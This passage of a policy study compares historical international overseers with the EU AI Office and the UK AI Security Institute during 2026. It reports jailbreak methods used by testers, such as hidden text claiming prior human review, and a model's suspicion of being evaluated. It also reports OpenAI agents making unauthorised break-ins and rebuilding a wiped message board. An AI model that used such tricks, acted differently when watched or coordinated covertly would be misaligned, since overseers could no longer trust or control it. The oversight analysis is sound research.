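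Civil society groups, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament argue in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, according to Uuk's newsletter. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing use and test results. They urge the Commission to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market, if the companies' answers are inadequate.

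The AI Office's right to evaluate models resembles the IAEA's right to inspect nuclear facilities, but the Office has no routine presence at the sites where companies build them. It usually has to decide that something needs examining before it asks for access. Its new whistleblower channel could help, because employees may know about an incident that the company has not reported or has understated.

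### American trade threats

The United States can make enforcement costly for European exporters who have nothing to do with AI. In June 2026 President Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries that were planning new taxes on digital services (Law360, *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). In July American lawmakers asked him to open a trade investigation into the EU's laws on digital markets and online content (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). That month he announced an investigation of EU trade practices and complained that fines on American technology companies were unfair (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*).

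The dispute continued in November, when the State Department said it opposed a proposed EU-wide digital levy. Around the same time, the administration proposed maximum tariffs of 20% to 40% on 14 trading partners, including the EU, over excess industrial capacity. It also said it planned to keep to lower rates agreed in trade deals, according to LB.ua's *Трамп застеріг ЄС від запровадження загальноєвропейського податку для технологічних гігантів* (2026). European governments could lose those lower rates if relations deteriorate.

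Most of these threats concerned taxes or older digital laws, so they are only indirect evidence of how Washington would react to a case under the AI Act. The threats have not stopped the EU from acting against American companies. McNeil reported at the end of July that the EU had fined large technology companies billions of euros within a week. But Bloomberg expects that investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could increase tensions, since Trump has made American dominance in AI central to his policy.

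European leaders hope that the Republicans' defeat in the November midterm elections will make international agreement on AI easier, according to a *Financial Times* report that Uuk summarises. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, when the Commission may be opening its first formal cases. But Trump will still be president, and his administration will conduct the trade investigations.

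## The UK AI Security Institute and American control of access to models

Staff at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) have *pre-release access*, which means they test some of the most capable models before the public can use them. The European Commission, by contrast, relies heavily on developers to tell it what has happened. But the Commission can fine a developer, while AISI has no legal right to see a model, delay its release or punish the company that built it. AISI's access depends on the developers' goodwill and, as events in September 2026 showed, on the American government's consent.

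Britain set up the institute in 2023, and it is the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to Business Standard. Ministers have not given it legal powers to match its funding. In July 2025, the minister Feryal Clark was asked in Parliament whether they planned to. She made no commitment and replied that existing regulators were best placed to deal with most AI at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

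The AI Security Institute works through voluntary arrangements. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, but these are not legally binding.

Outsiders cannot tell how often developers refuse the institute access to their models. In January 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute early access to their models, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. He said the government did not give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

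### What the institute tests

Some tests measure what a model can do. In cybersecurity, for example, testers give a model tasks such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a practice network, and record the longest one it can finish without help, measured by the time a human expert would need. In December 2025 the UK government reported that the length of some cybersecurity tasks models could finish unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had found that it was doubling faster.

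Such results can be useful to Britain even if the developer changes nothing. In April 2026 the institute found that Anthropic's new Mythos model was much better at cyberattacks than earlier models. About a week after Anthropic announced the model, ministers cited that finding in the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026).

Other tests measure how hard it is to get past a model's safeguards. Testers look for a *universal jailbreak*, a method that makes the model answer a wide range of harmful requests it would normally refuse. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than seven hours in the later one. They still broke the safeguards of every system they tested.

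### Changes that developers made

Developers' own accounts are the clearest evidence that the institute influences them. In September 2025 Anthropic described its work with the British and American institutes in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*. It had given government testers early versions of its safeguards, internal documents and the scores that its filters assigned to each exchange. The testers found that they could fool a filter with hidden text claiming that a human had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic fixed the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic redesigned the safeguards because patching that one method would have left similar ones open.

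OpenAI published a similar account the same month. The British institute had sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product and to others by retraining its filters or changing how it enforced its policies.

Both companies had an interest in showing that they cooperate, and Anthropic did not separate the British findings from the American ones. But the changes are better evidence of influence than most of the recommendations Meta says it has implemented, because they are specific and the companies link them to particular discoveries.

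The institute and the developers wanted much the same thing in these cases. A company that sells a model with filters does not want outsiders to defeat them, and government experts were offering to find the weaknesses before anyone else did. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, α was high. The institute's and the developers' interests could diverge sharply over delaying or cancelling a release, and neither company described doing either because of what the institute found.

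### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours, according to the Office of Senator Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026).

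The Commerce Department's letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way round Fable's safeguards. The method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws it had seen the model find were minor and that other public models could find them too. It obeyed the order but argued that almost no new model could go on sale if the government applied the same standard to every company.

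The British institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and no tester had found a universal jailbreak by the time of the order. But Britain had no say in the withdrawal, which cut off British customers along with everyone else. Other allies objected to decisions of this kind. An Emirati official told Axios that partners wanted to apply similar standards together "rather than having something that gets imposed" (Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026)).

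Anthropic and the Commerce Department negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Both models were available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

OpenAI restricted a release without being ordered to. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying that the government had requested this. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July. The Center for American Progress argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI's compliance two weeks later fits that reading, though OpenAI may also have wanted to stay on good terms with a government that was a customer.

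### The early-access framework

President Trump signed an executive order on early access ten days before the Commerce Department's letter. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks.

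Under the framework, a developer can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government then choose together. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, points out that this gives the United States an exclusive preview. The order does not mention allied governments, so a body such as the British institute would have to wait for access like any other partner.

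The administration finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that a government may reasonably review powerful models before release. She objects to a process without published criteria or deadlines, in which companies probably comply because resisting would be worse for them. She suggests publishing the capability level that triggers a review while keeping the tests classified, much as export rules have long included public thresholds for encryption and computer hardware.

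### American review before British testing

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, but only to approved American organisations. It was the first Anthropic model that the institute had not tested before release, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to give more partners access, in the United States and abroad, as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for the restriction but could not confirm it, according to the *Financial Times* report summarised in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of how losing access to the best models would affect Britain.

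On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the United States had tested them. A British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior American official told Politico that the government wanted to secure its own systems before partners received the models. The official justified the request by saying "they're American companies" and said this was the policy for every new frontier model. Both companies declined to comment on the request.

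British officials played down the UK AI Security Institute's lack of access to Mythos 5.1. Its director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but he stressed that the institute still had early access to other leading models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

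The American explanation is incomplete. A rule that the United States goes first would delay British testing, and the June executive order provides for such a delay, but the rule does not explain why the institute still lacked Mythos 5.1 after American organisations had begun using it. It is also unclear whether the policy was as settled as the official suggested, because the institute had received both Mythos and Fable before their release earlier in the year. American officials may have seen those models first, but nobody has published the order in which the two countries received them.

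On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. Narayan announced the next day that Britain had kept its access. He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles III had hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to Narayan's lobbying.

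All of these explanations come from the British side. Spokespeople for Trump and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in The Business Times, *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. The administration was also changing its approach in other ways. Two days before the *Telegraph* report, its new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. British lobbying may have been decisive, or it may have encouraged a change the administration was already moving towards.

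Narayan told Bloomberg that "when you're reliant on someone else's technology" you have to be "clear-eyed" about how long any outcome will last, according to NDTV Profit. In his speech, he said that Britain needed more AI technology of its own.

He named Google's Gemini 4 Argon as the model being tested, although the American request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Better evidence that access had recovered came in December, when the institute published results from a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

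| Model | Did the institute have it before release? | Who said so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Yes | British minister in the House of Lords, June 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Yes | Cabinet Office and de Zoete, September |
| Mythos 5.1 | No | De Zoete, September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Yes | Narayan, October |
| Mythos 5.2 | Yes | The institute, December |

The December results also showed a limit of testing that is unrelated to American control of access. In 96% of cases, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently when it isn't, so the institute could have full access and still learn less than it needs to.

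### How far the American government controls the developers

In June the US government withdrew two commercial models worldwide in one evening. By September it could apparently keep a model from a close ally's testers just by asking. The British institute had no comparable power. By default, a release goes ahead whether or not the institute has tested the model, which favours the developer, and Mythos 5.1 went to its American users on schedule.

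The government's legal position is weaker than this record suggests. The executive order disclaims mandatory licensing, and Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. The June order invoked export-control law, but Anthropic settled the dispute by negotiation, so no court ruled on whether that law authorizes such an order. In August five senators asked the administration which legal powers it was relying on and how a company could appeal. The government can keep using authority it may not have until a developer is willing to challenge it in court.

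Commercial damage is another constraint. The senators warned that customers who cannot predict whether an American model will stay available may choose Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the June order. The rise may have had other causes, but the warning is plausible because the best Chinese open-weight model is only about three months behind. The US government cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. Its framework exempts open-source models, according to leaks that Axios obtained and The Blaze described in *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026).

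Control over release also has little effect on what happens inside a laboratory, where the break-ins disclosed in July began. The early-access period starts when a developer is preparing to share a model with partners, and by then employees may have been running it for months.

### The network of institutes

Other governments have founded bodies like the British one. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes formed in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes its work more accurately.

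The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first joint test by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, described in *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. They ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 to see whether different institutes would get comparable results. The exercise was useful because governments that measure risk differently will find it hard to agree on how to respond. But anyone could download Llama 3.1, so the institutes did not need a developer to give them access.

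The network cannot demand a model, inspect a company or bind its members. Its members also cannot freely share what they learn. A developer that shows its unreleased model to one institute may stop doing so if the details reach nine others, and some findings about how to break a model would help attackers. The 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States promised shared access to models, but it did not prevent the American request in September 2026.

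Members can still share methods. In April 2026 Britain said it would publish advice at the institutes' July meeting on how to evaluate models, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). It also wanted to work more closely with countries such as France, Germany and Canada. That would give Britain more partners, but none of them hosts the American companies whose models it most wants to test.

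### Evaluators inside the companies

The British institute's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 became widely known on 9 September 2026. The same day, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish.

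OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the organisations to delay publication.

These evaluators could see things the British institute normally cannot, such as how a company uses a model internally before anyone outside has heard of it. Their right to publish also gives them some leverage, because a critical report would embarrass a company that had invited them in.

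Redaction could weaken that leverage. KBR, for example, chose what to delete from audits of its work before the board monitoring Iraqi oil money saw them. Anthropic's promise to keep redactions narrow is stronger than anything that board obtained, but its value depends on who decides what counts as narrow.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. A bank examiner who finds a serious problem can report it to a regulator with the power to restrict the bank's business. METR can tell the company and the public, but the company decides what to do.

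The contracts also leave the American government's power over access intact. If it issued an order like the one in June to OpenAI, any foreign staff of the company's four assessors would lose access. One of those assessors, Apollo Research, began in London.

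## What decided whether the overseers had influence

The table compares the eight overseers. The last column gives the change that each can most plausibly claim to have caused, so it shows them at their best.

| Overseer | Formal authority | Who held control | If the overseer had not decided | Source of information | Leverage | Clearest change in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, through the Combined Policy Committee | Veto over use of the atomic bomb | US government | No use against others, on paper | American officials; British scientists kept out of the plutonium work | Uranium, once it had a stockpile | Limits on British commercial use lifted, 1948 |
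| Far Eastern Commission | Make policy for Japan, review orders | US government and MacArthur | Existing orders stayed in force | MacArthur's headquarters; published drafts | Allied approval | Ministers had to be civilians, 1946 |
| Intelsat's other members | Vote on satellites, budgets and large contracts | COMSAT | Large contracts waited; COMSAT stayed manager | COMSAT, whose accounts they could inspect | Ground stations and telephone traffic | End of the American veto, 1973 |
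| IAEA | Inspect nuclear material, report violations | The inspected state | Undeclared sites stayed closed | State records, checked by its own inspectors | UN sanctions, if the permanent members agreed | Iraq's weapons programme dismantled, 1991–94 |
| Board monitoring Iraqi oil money | Approve auditors, see records, publish audits | CPA | Spending continued | CPA records, through outside auditors | Publicity | CPA had to choose another auditor, 2004 |
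| Meta's Oversight Board | Rule on posts, advise on policy | Meta | Meta's decision stood | Meta | Its approval | Trump's indefinite suspension became a two-year one, 2021 |
| European Commission | Demand information, fine, restrict sales | The developers and the US government | Models stayed on sale | Mostly the developers | The European market | Developers had to answer its questions, 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | The developers and the US government | Releases went ahead | Its own tests of models the developers supplied | Skills the developers wanted | Two developers repaired their safeguards, 2025 |

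Formal authority did not reliably predict whether overseers had influence. Britain had a veto over the use of the atomic bomb but did not change a target or a date. Britain's AI Security Institute has no legal powers, yet Anthropic redesigned its safeguards after the institute and American government testers got past them.

Most of the changes were small. Only Intelsat's members and the inspectors in Iraq after 1991 got a dominant actor to give up something it had tried hard to keep.

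### Whether the overseer decided early enough

Timing helps explain why the Far Eastern Commission got its requirement that ministers be civilians into Japan's draft constitution, but changed nothing when it voted to review the finished text.

Britain's consent to the atomic bombing also came beforehand, but after the Americans had chosen a target. An overseer's influence seems to depend on whether it decides before the dominant actor has settled on a plan, which may be long before that actor carries it out.

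Oversight that starts late can still work if other states are prepared to use force. Iraq, for example, had spent years on its weapons programme before inspectors began to demolish it.

### Whether silence let the work go on

If the board in Iraq did not agree, the CPA could still spend money but could not appoint an auditor. The board got its way on the auditor's appointment, but the CPA had spent or committed most of the money before the first audit arrived.

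World trade law went through a similar change. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), either party to a dispute could block a panel's ruling, and members used sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which replaced it in 1995, adopts a ruling unless every member rejects it. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) argues that governments could not have agreed to the deeper trade commitments of that period without stronger enforcement. But the new rule depended on an appeals body, and the United States later refused to approve replacements for its members. The appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019, and a losing country could then stall a ruling by appealing.

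A favourable default rule did even less for Britain. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed at Hyde Park that atomic collaboration would continue after the war "unless and until terminated by joint agreement", in words the State Department later quoted. Congress ended most of it in 1946 without asking Britain. Such a rule protects an overseer only when the dominant actor cannot get what it wants without the overseer's cooperation. The CPA would have gained little by paying for an audit that the board would not accept, but Congress could pass its law without British help.

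### Whether the overseer had its own information

The board in Iraq and Meta's Oversight Board both suffered from relying on the organisations they oversaw. Congress and a newspaper found out more than either board had.

The IAEA did much better at finding things out in North Korea, but what it found did not stop the country from getting the bomb. Downs and colleagues, citing the strategist Fred Iklé's article "After Detection—What?", argue that exposure is useful mainly for the reaction it provokes. North Korea's neighbours and the great powers did react, but not strongly enough to make it open the sites to inspectors.

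Overseers also need much less inside information on some subjects than on others. The Chinese delegation noticed the problem with Article 9 by reading the draft. Intelsat's members could see without inspections that COMSAT had 61% of the votes. A regulator that wants to know what an AI model did during an internal test is more like the IAEA, because the evidence is on someone else's premises.

### Whether members had something the dominant actor needed

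The committee meeting that recorded Britain's consent to the bombing also dealt with uranium. According to the State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee*, the members agreed that all the ore their joint trust received during the war should go to American weapons production. The British pointed out that this would leave them without a reserve, but they still gave up material they might later have bargained with.

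Britain later used its stockpile to win some concessions, but the Americans could withhold Marshall aid in return. Leverage therefore depends on what each side can withhold from the other.

Leverage also has little effect if those who hold it will not use it. China could have put heavy pressure on North Korea in 1993 but feared the consequences. The AI Security Institute does not fit this explanation well, because it could not punish a developer that ignored its findings. It offered skills that the developers wanted, which was enough to give it influence while both sides were trying to fix the same vulnerabilities.

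### Whether the overseer had allies inside

Intelsat's other members had allies among the American officials who argued against keeping the veto, and the board in Iraq had some in Congress.

Britain's ally in the bomb project was President Roosevelt, but the United States did not keep his promise after he died. The Far Eastern Commission's ally was its American chairman, General McCoy, who could not give MacArthur orders.

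These cases suggest that allies in a government help only if they hold a post that lets them shape the decision when it is made. In Intelsat, the officials who favoured concessions were drafting the American negotiating position.

### Whether the demand was specific and cheap

The AI Security Institute could show developers exactly how it had got past a filter, and they could fix the filter without giving up a product. The rule on civilian ministers took one sentence. In both cases the overseer could also check whether it had got what it asked for.

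Some requests that looked just as easy failed. Meta left the word "transgenderism" in its hate speech rules, and MacArthur resisted a public notice about the constitutional review. Granting either request would have taken little work, but the dominant actor would have had to publicly back away from something it had just done.

Expensive demands sometimes succeed too. *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory* (Keohane and Martin 1995) cites Ronald Mitchell's research on oil pollution as evidence that treaties can work. Mitchell found that new rules about ships' tanks greatly reduced deliberate discharges at sea. A new type of tank costs a shipowner money, but an inspector can see whether it is there, so being easy to check may matter more than being cheap.

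None of the six explanations fits every case, but they fit better if we separate large changes from small ones. Most of the small changes came from early, specific requests that were easy to meet. Both large changes came when other states could attack the dominant actor or deny it something it needed.

### Four cases with the same dominant actor

The four cases in which the United States held effective control are the closest comparison available, and it made a large concession in only one of them.

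| | Bomb project | Japan | Intelsat | Iraqi oil money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted for the United States | Army, then civilian officials | A general | A private company and the State Department | A temporary occupation authority |
| Could it do the work alone? | Yes, except for uranium | Yes | No | Yes |
| Could the others keep withholding something? | Only from 1946 | Very little | Yes | No, once the resolution had passed |
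| Setting | War, then secret diplomacy | Military occupation | Peacetime business | Military occupation |
| Large American concession? | No | No | Yes | No |

The third row suggests that overseers need leverage that lasts. In May 2003 the United States wanted the Security Council's approval to spend Iraq's income, and the council created the monitoring board as part of the bargain. The council could not withdraw its approval later, because the United States could veto a new resolution. In Japan, the other Allies had accepted American responsibility for the occupation before any Allied body existed to supervise it, according to Gale's *Records of the Far Eastern Commission, 1945-1952*. Intelsat's members, by contrast, owned the ground stations, and COMSAT needed more stations every year.

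Intelsat differed from the other three cases in several ways, so the comparison cannot prove that the need for partners was decisive. Its members were negotiating about telephone calls, while the other cases involved atomic weapons or occupied countries. A 1962 law already directed COMSAT to work with other nations, and the interim agreement set a date for renegotiation. The dominant actors also differed, and MacArthur's headquarters had very different reasons to resist than a company with shareholders did.

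In documents from the time, American officials gave the fear of losing partners as a reason to drop the veto, which makes the explanation more convincing. The uranium shortage had also made the government more willing to bargain in the atomic talks.

### Whether institutions constrain powerful states

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether international institutions have any effect of their own. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a competition for power, doubt it. Mearsheimer (1994) argues in *The False Promise of International Institutions* that the strongest states create and shape institutions to preserve or increase their own power. He thinks institutions matter only on the margins, because the distribution of power determines what states do. He was writing about war and peace, but the argument extends naturally to oversight.

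Much of the table fits this view. The states that can veto UN sanctions are also exempt from compulsory nuclear inspection. When the British veto lapsed in 1948, an American briefing in the State Department's files listed it among the "embarrassing political provisions" that the talks had eliminated. A sentence about civilian ministers and a change of auditor are effects of about the size Mearsheimer would expect.

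Intelsat is harder for a realist to explain, because the United States reduced its own voting power while its technology was still well ahead. A realist could reply that a worldwide network served American interests better than a veto did. This is probably true, but such a network needed other members, and they obtained a real change by making their participation depend on the rules.

Keohane and Martin ask why governments would invest money and reputation in institutions that make no difference. They argue that an institution's effect varies with the power and interests around it, and that it often works by giving states information they would otherwise lack. They concede that researchers can rarely find a case in which only the institution changed, so they suggest looking instead for times when power shifted and the rules did not.

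Iran comes close to meeting that description. The IAEA's Board had the same right to report Iran to the Security Council in 2006 and 2026, but relations among the great powers had changed and the Council acted only in 2006. This supports the realists. The European Commission is a rough test in the other direction. Economic power had not shifted much between Europe and the American developers when the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, yet it could then demand documents that it previously had to request as a favour. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had another reason to cooperate, because they had disclosed serious incidents only days earlier.

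Ruggie (1995) disputes Mearsheimer's history, arguing that American policymakers after the Second World War had institutional aims of their own, which they pursued through the United Nations, NATO and European unification despite opposition from realists at home. If he is right, an institution does more than reflect one fixed American interest, because Americans disagreed about what that interest was, as McCoy and MacArthur did on a smaller scale.

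Abbott and Snidal (1998), in *Why States Act Through Formal International Organizations*, explain what formal organisations can do that governments meeting informally cannot. They emphasise centralisation, meaning a permanent structure with its own staff, and independence from individual members. The IAEA has both, and rival governments can use its measurements when they would not trust each other's spies. The board in Iraq was independent but had no office in Baghdad and very little staff. The Combined Policy Committee was hardly independent, because its members represented the governments making the decisions.

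Abbott and Snidal's argument is better at explaining why states find these bodies useful than whether a dominant actor obeys them. The actor being supervised can also find them useful. The Pentagon, for instance, cited the Iraq board's audits when it defended its spending before Congress.

Weaker states have their own reasons to want a written charter. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* argues that the founders of the main post-war bodies included legal safeguards to balance the interests of powerful and weaker members. Stone concludes that formal rules generally protect weaker states, while informal practices mainly serve powerful ones. Intelsat's rules protected its weaker members by requiring a conference at which COMSAT's share of the votes did not count. The Far Eastern Commission's rules protected weaker members much less, because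 they also gave the United States a veto.

### Why good compliance may mean that little was asked

States mostly keep the agreements they sign, often without any threat of punishment. Antonia Chayes and Abram Chayes, who had been the State Department's legal adviser during the first Intelsat talks, concluded that enforcement is usually the wrong remedy for violations. They blamed most of them on vague rules, lack of capacity, and social or economic changes that governments could not control. They recommended technical help, more openness and better ways of settling disputes.

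Downs and colleagues think this mistakes compliance with easy agreements for good behaviour. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras play just as accurately after a 75% cut in rehearsals. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without noticing that the orchestras have switched to easier music. Governments also choose what to commit to, and they rarely spend years negotiating rules they expect to break.

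On this view, the proper question is how *deep* an agreement is, meaning how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done anyway. In one example, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more in the short run by cheating. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits. If one country cheats, the other can retaliate by going back to high tariffs.

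A benefit is worth 95% as much if it arrives one period later. A party that cheats and faces two periods of retaliation therefore loses 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times the treaty's per-period benefit, which is enough to sustain a 5% cut. Under permanent retaliation it loses 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19 times that benefit, but even this cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

This argument makes several apparently good records weaker evidence of influence. MacArthur put up little resistance to the Far Eastern Commission's basic principles because they followed an American paper he already had. The recognised nuclear powers can easily comply with inspection of sites they choose themselves. Meta's claim to have acted on 80% of its Oversight Board's recommendations shows little without some measure of how much each one would have changed.

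The Chayeses' explanation still fits part of the evidence. Danger and technical problems had a lot to do with Iraq's missing oil meters, and the dispute over whether the EU's AI Act covers internal testing comes from unclear drafting. But the explanation does not fit KBR's 463 deletions or the naval limits of the 1920s and 1930s, under which Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% over its announced size.

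Downs and colleagues concede that some deep agreements had little enforcement. One was the treaty at the end of the Cold War that cut American and Soviet strategic warheads by about 40%. They suspect it was shallower than it looked, because the Soviet system that had built the weapons was disappearing.

Their model also leaves out a case that the AI Security Institute's work illustrates, in which a developer does not know about a flaw and may repair it willingly once testers reveal it. The developer's behaviour then changes a good deal, although it was never tempted to cheat. Overseers can have real influence this way without any power to punish, but only on matters where the developer would agree with them if it had the same information.

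### How much eight cases can establish

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and there are only eight cases. Several of the conditions also tend to occur together. For example, an overseer that the dominant actor needs is likely to have better access to information and more allies inside that actor, so it is hard to tell which of the three gave the overseer influence.

Seven of the eight cases involved oversight of American officials or companies. Some of the pattern may therefore come from American politics, where Congress can undo a president's promises, and might not hold for a Chinese developer. The cases are also well documented partly because they led to quarrels, and oversight that worked quietly would have left fewer records.

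Every entry in the table's last column depends on a judgment about what would have happened without the overseer. That judgment is most reliable where a document shows what the dominant actor wanted beforehand, as with the civilian rule in Japan. The European Commission's influence is much harder to judge, because its powers had applied for only four months by December 2026.

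## Proposals for international oversight of frontier AI

Current proposals differ mainly in the powers they would give the overseer. Some would create a body that sets standards and checks whether states or companies meet them. Others would have governments jointly build or own the most capable models. AI companies have also proposed oversight bodies. So far, the proposals that would give the overseer the least power have the most political support.

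### A new international institution

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the best-known proposal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September 2026. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed it, including the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore and the president of the European Commission. They want companies to accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and they want governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

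Støre compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but the text mentions neither inspectors nor penalties. A power to convene states would not prevent a developer from training its model while they talked, unless governments had agreed in advance that work must stop. Hindustan Times pointed out that the call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or make testing compulsory.

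The United States and China, which have the leading developers, had not signed by the next day, and neither had Britain, France, Japan or India, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Some signatories do have leverage, though the call does not commit them to using it. The Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, and the Commission can fine developers that sell in Europe.

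On 22 September President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reported. He said his government would monitor the technology through the Department of Justice instead, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The day before, he had promised to keep the American lead over China and posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!", as quoted in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. He objects to international control as such, so a better-designed institution would probably not satisfy him. His administration does still talk to other governments about AI, and that same week American and Chinese officials were discussing a channel for raising concerns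 about it.

In October a group of scientists also called for an international body to oversee advanced AI. On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, told a summit in Barbados that countries should develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by "independent and credible oversight". He suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (*UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, The Express Tribune, 2026).

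The summit's organisers sought common methods that each state could adapt, rather than a treaty or binding rules, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. By the close, Guterres was asking members to "begin discussions", according to RTTNews' *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He leaves office at the end of December, and in late November the UN had not yet chosen his successor.

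The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and a forum where governments discuss rules, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, according to the Korean site iNews24. The panel published its first brief, on the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, on the day of the Norwegian and Finnish call. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) recounts the brief's findings. OpenAI's engineers had seen some unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. When they wiped a message board that the agents had set up, the agents built another within days of the tests restarting. The panel can therefore explain an incident to governments that have no experts of their own, but it has no power to enter a laboratory or halt a test.

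### Inspecting companies or certifying states

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes in much more detail how an institution like the IAEA could work. Countries would first pass laws requiring companies to notify their government before a very large training run, and regulators might later have to approve such runs in advance. An International AI Agency would then align the national rules, monitor compliance and eventually inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also help other countries benefit from the technology. Requiring approval before training would give regulators a say before a developer reached the kind of internal test in which the summer's break-ins began.

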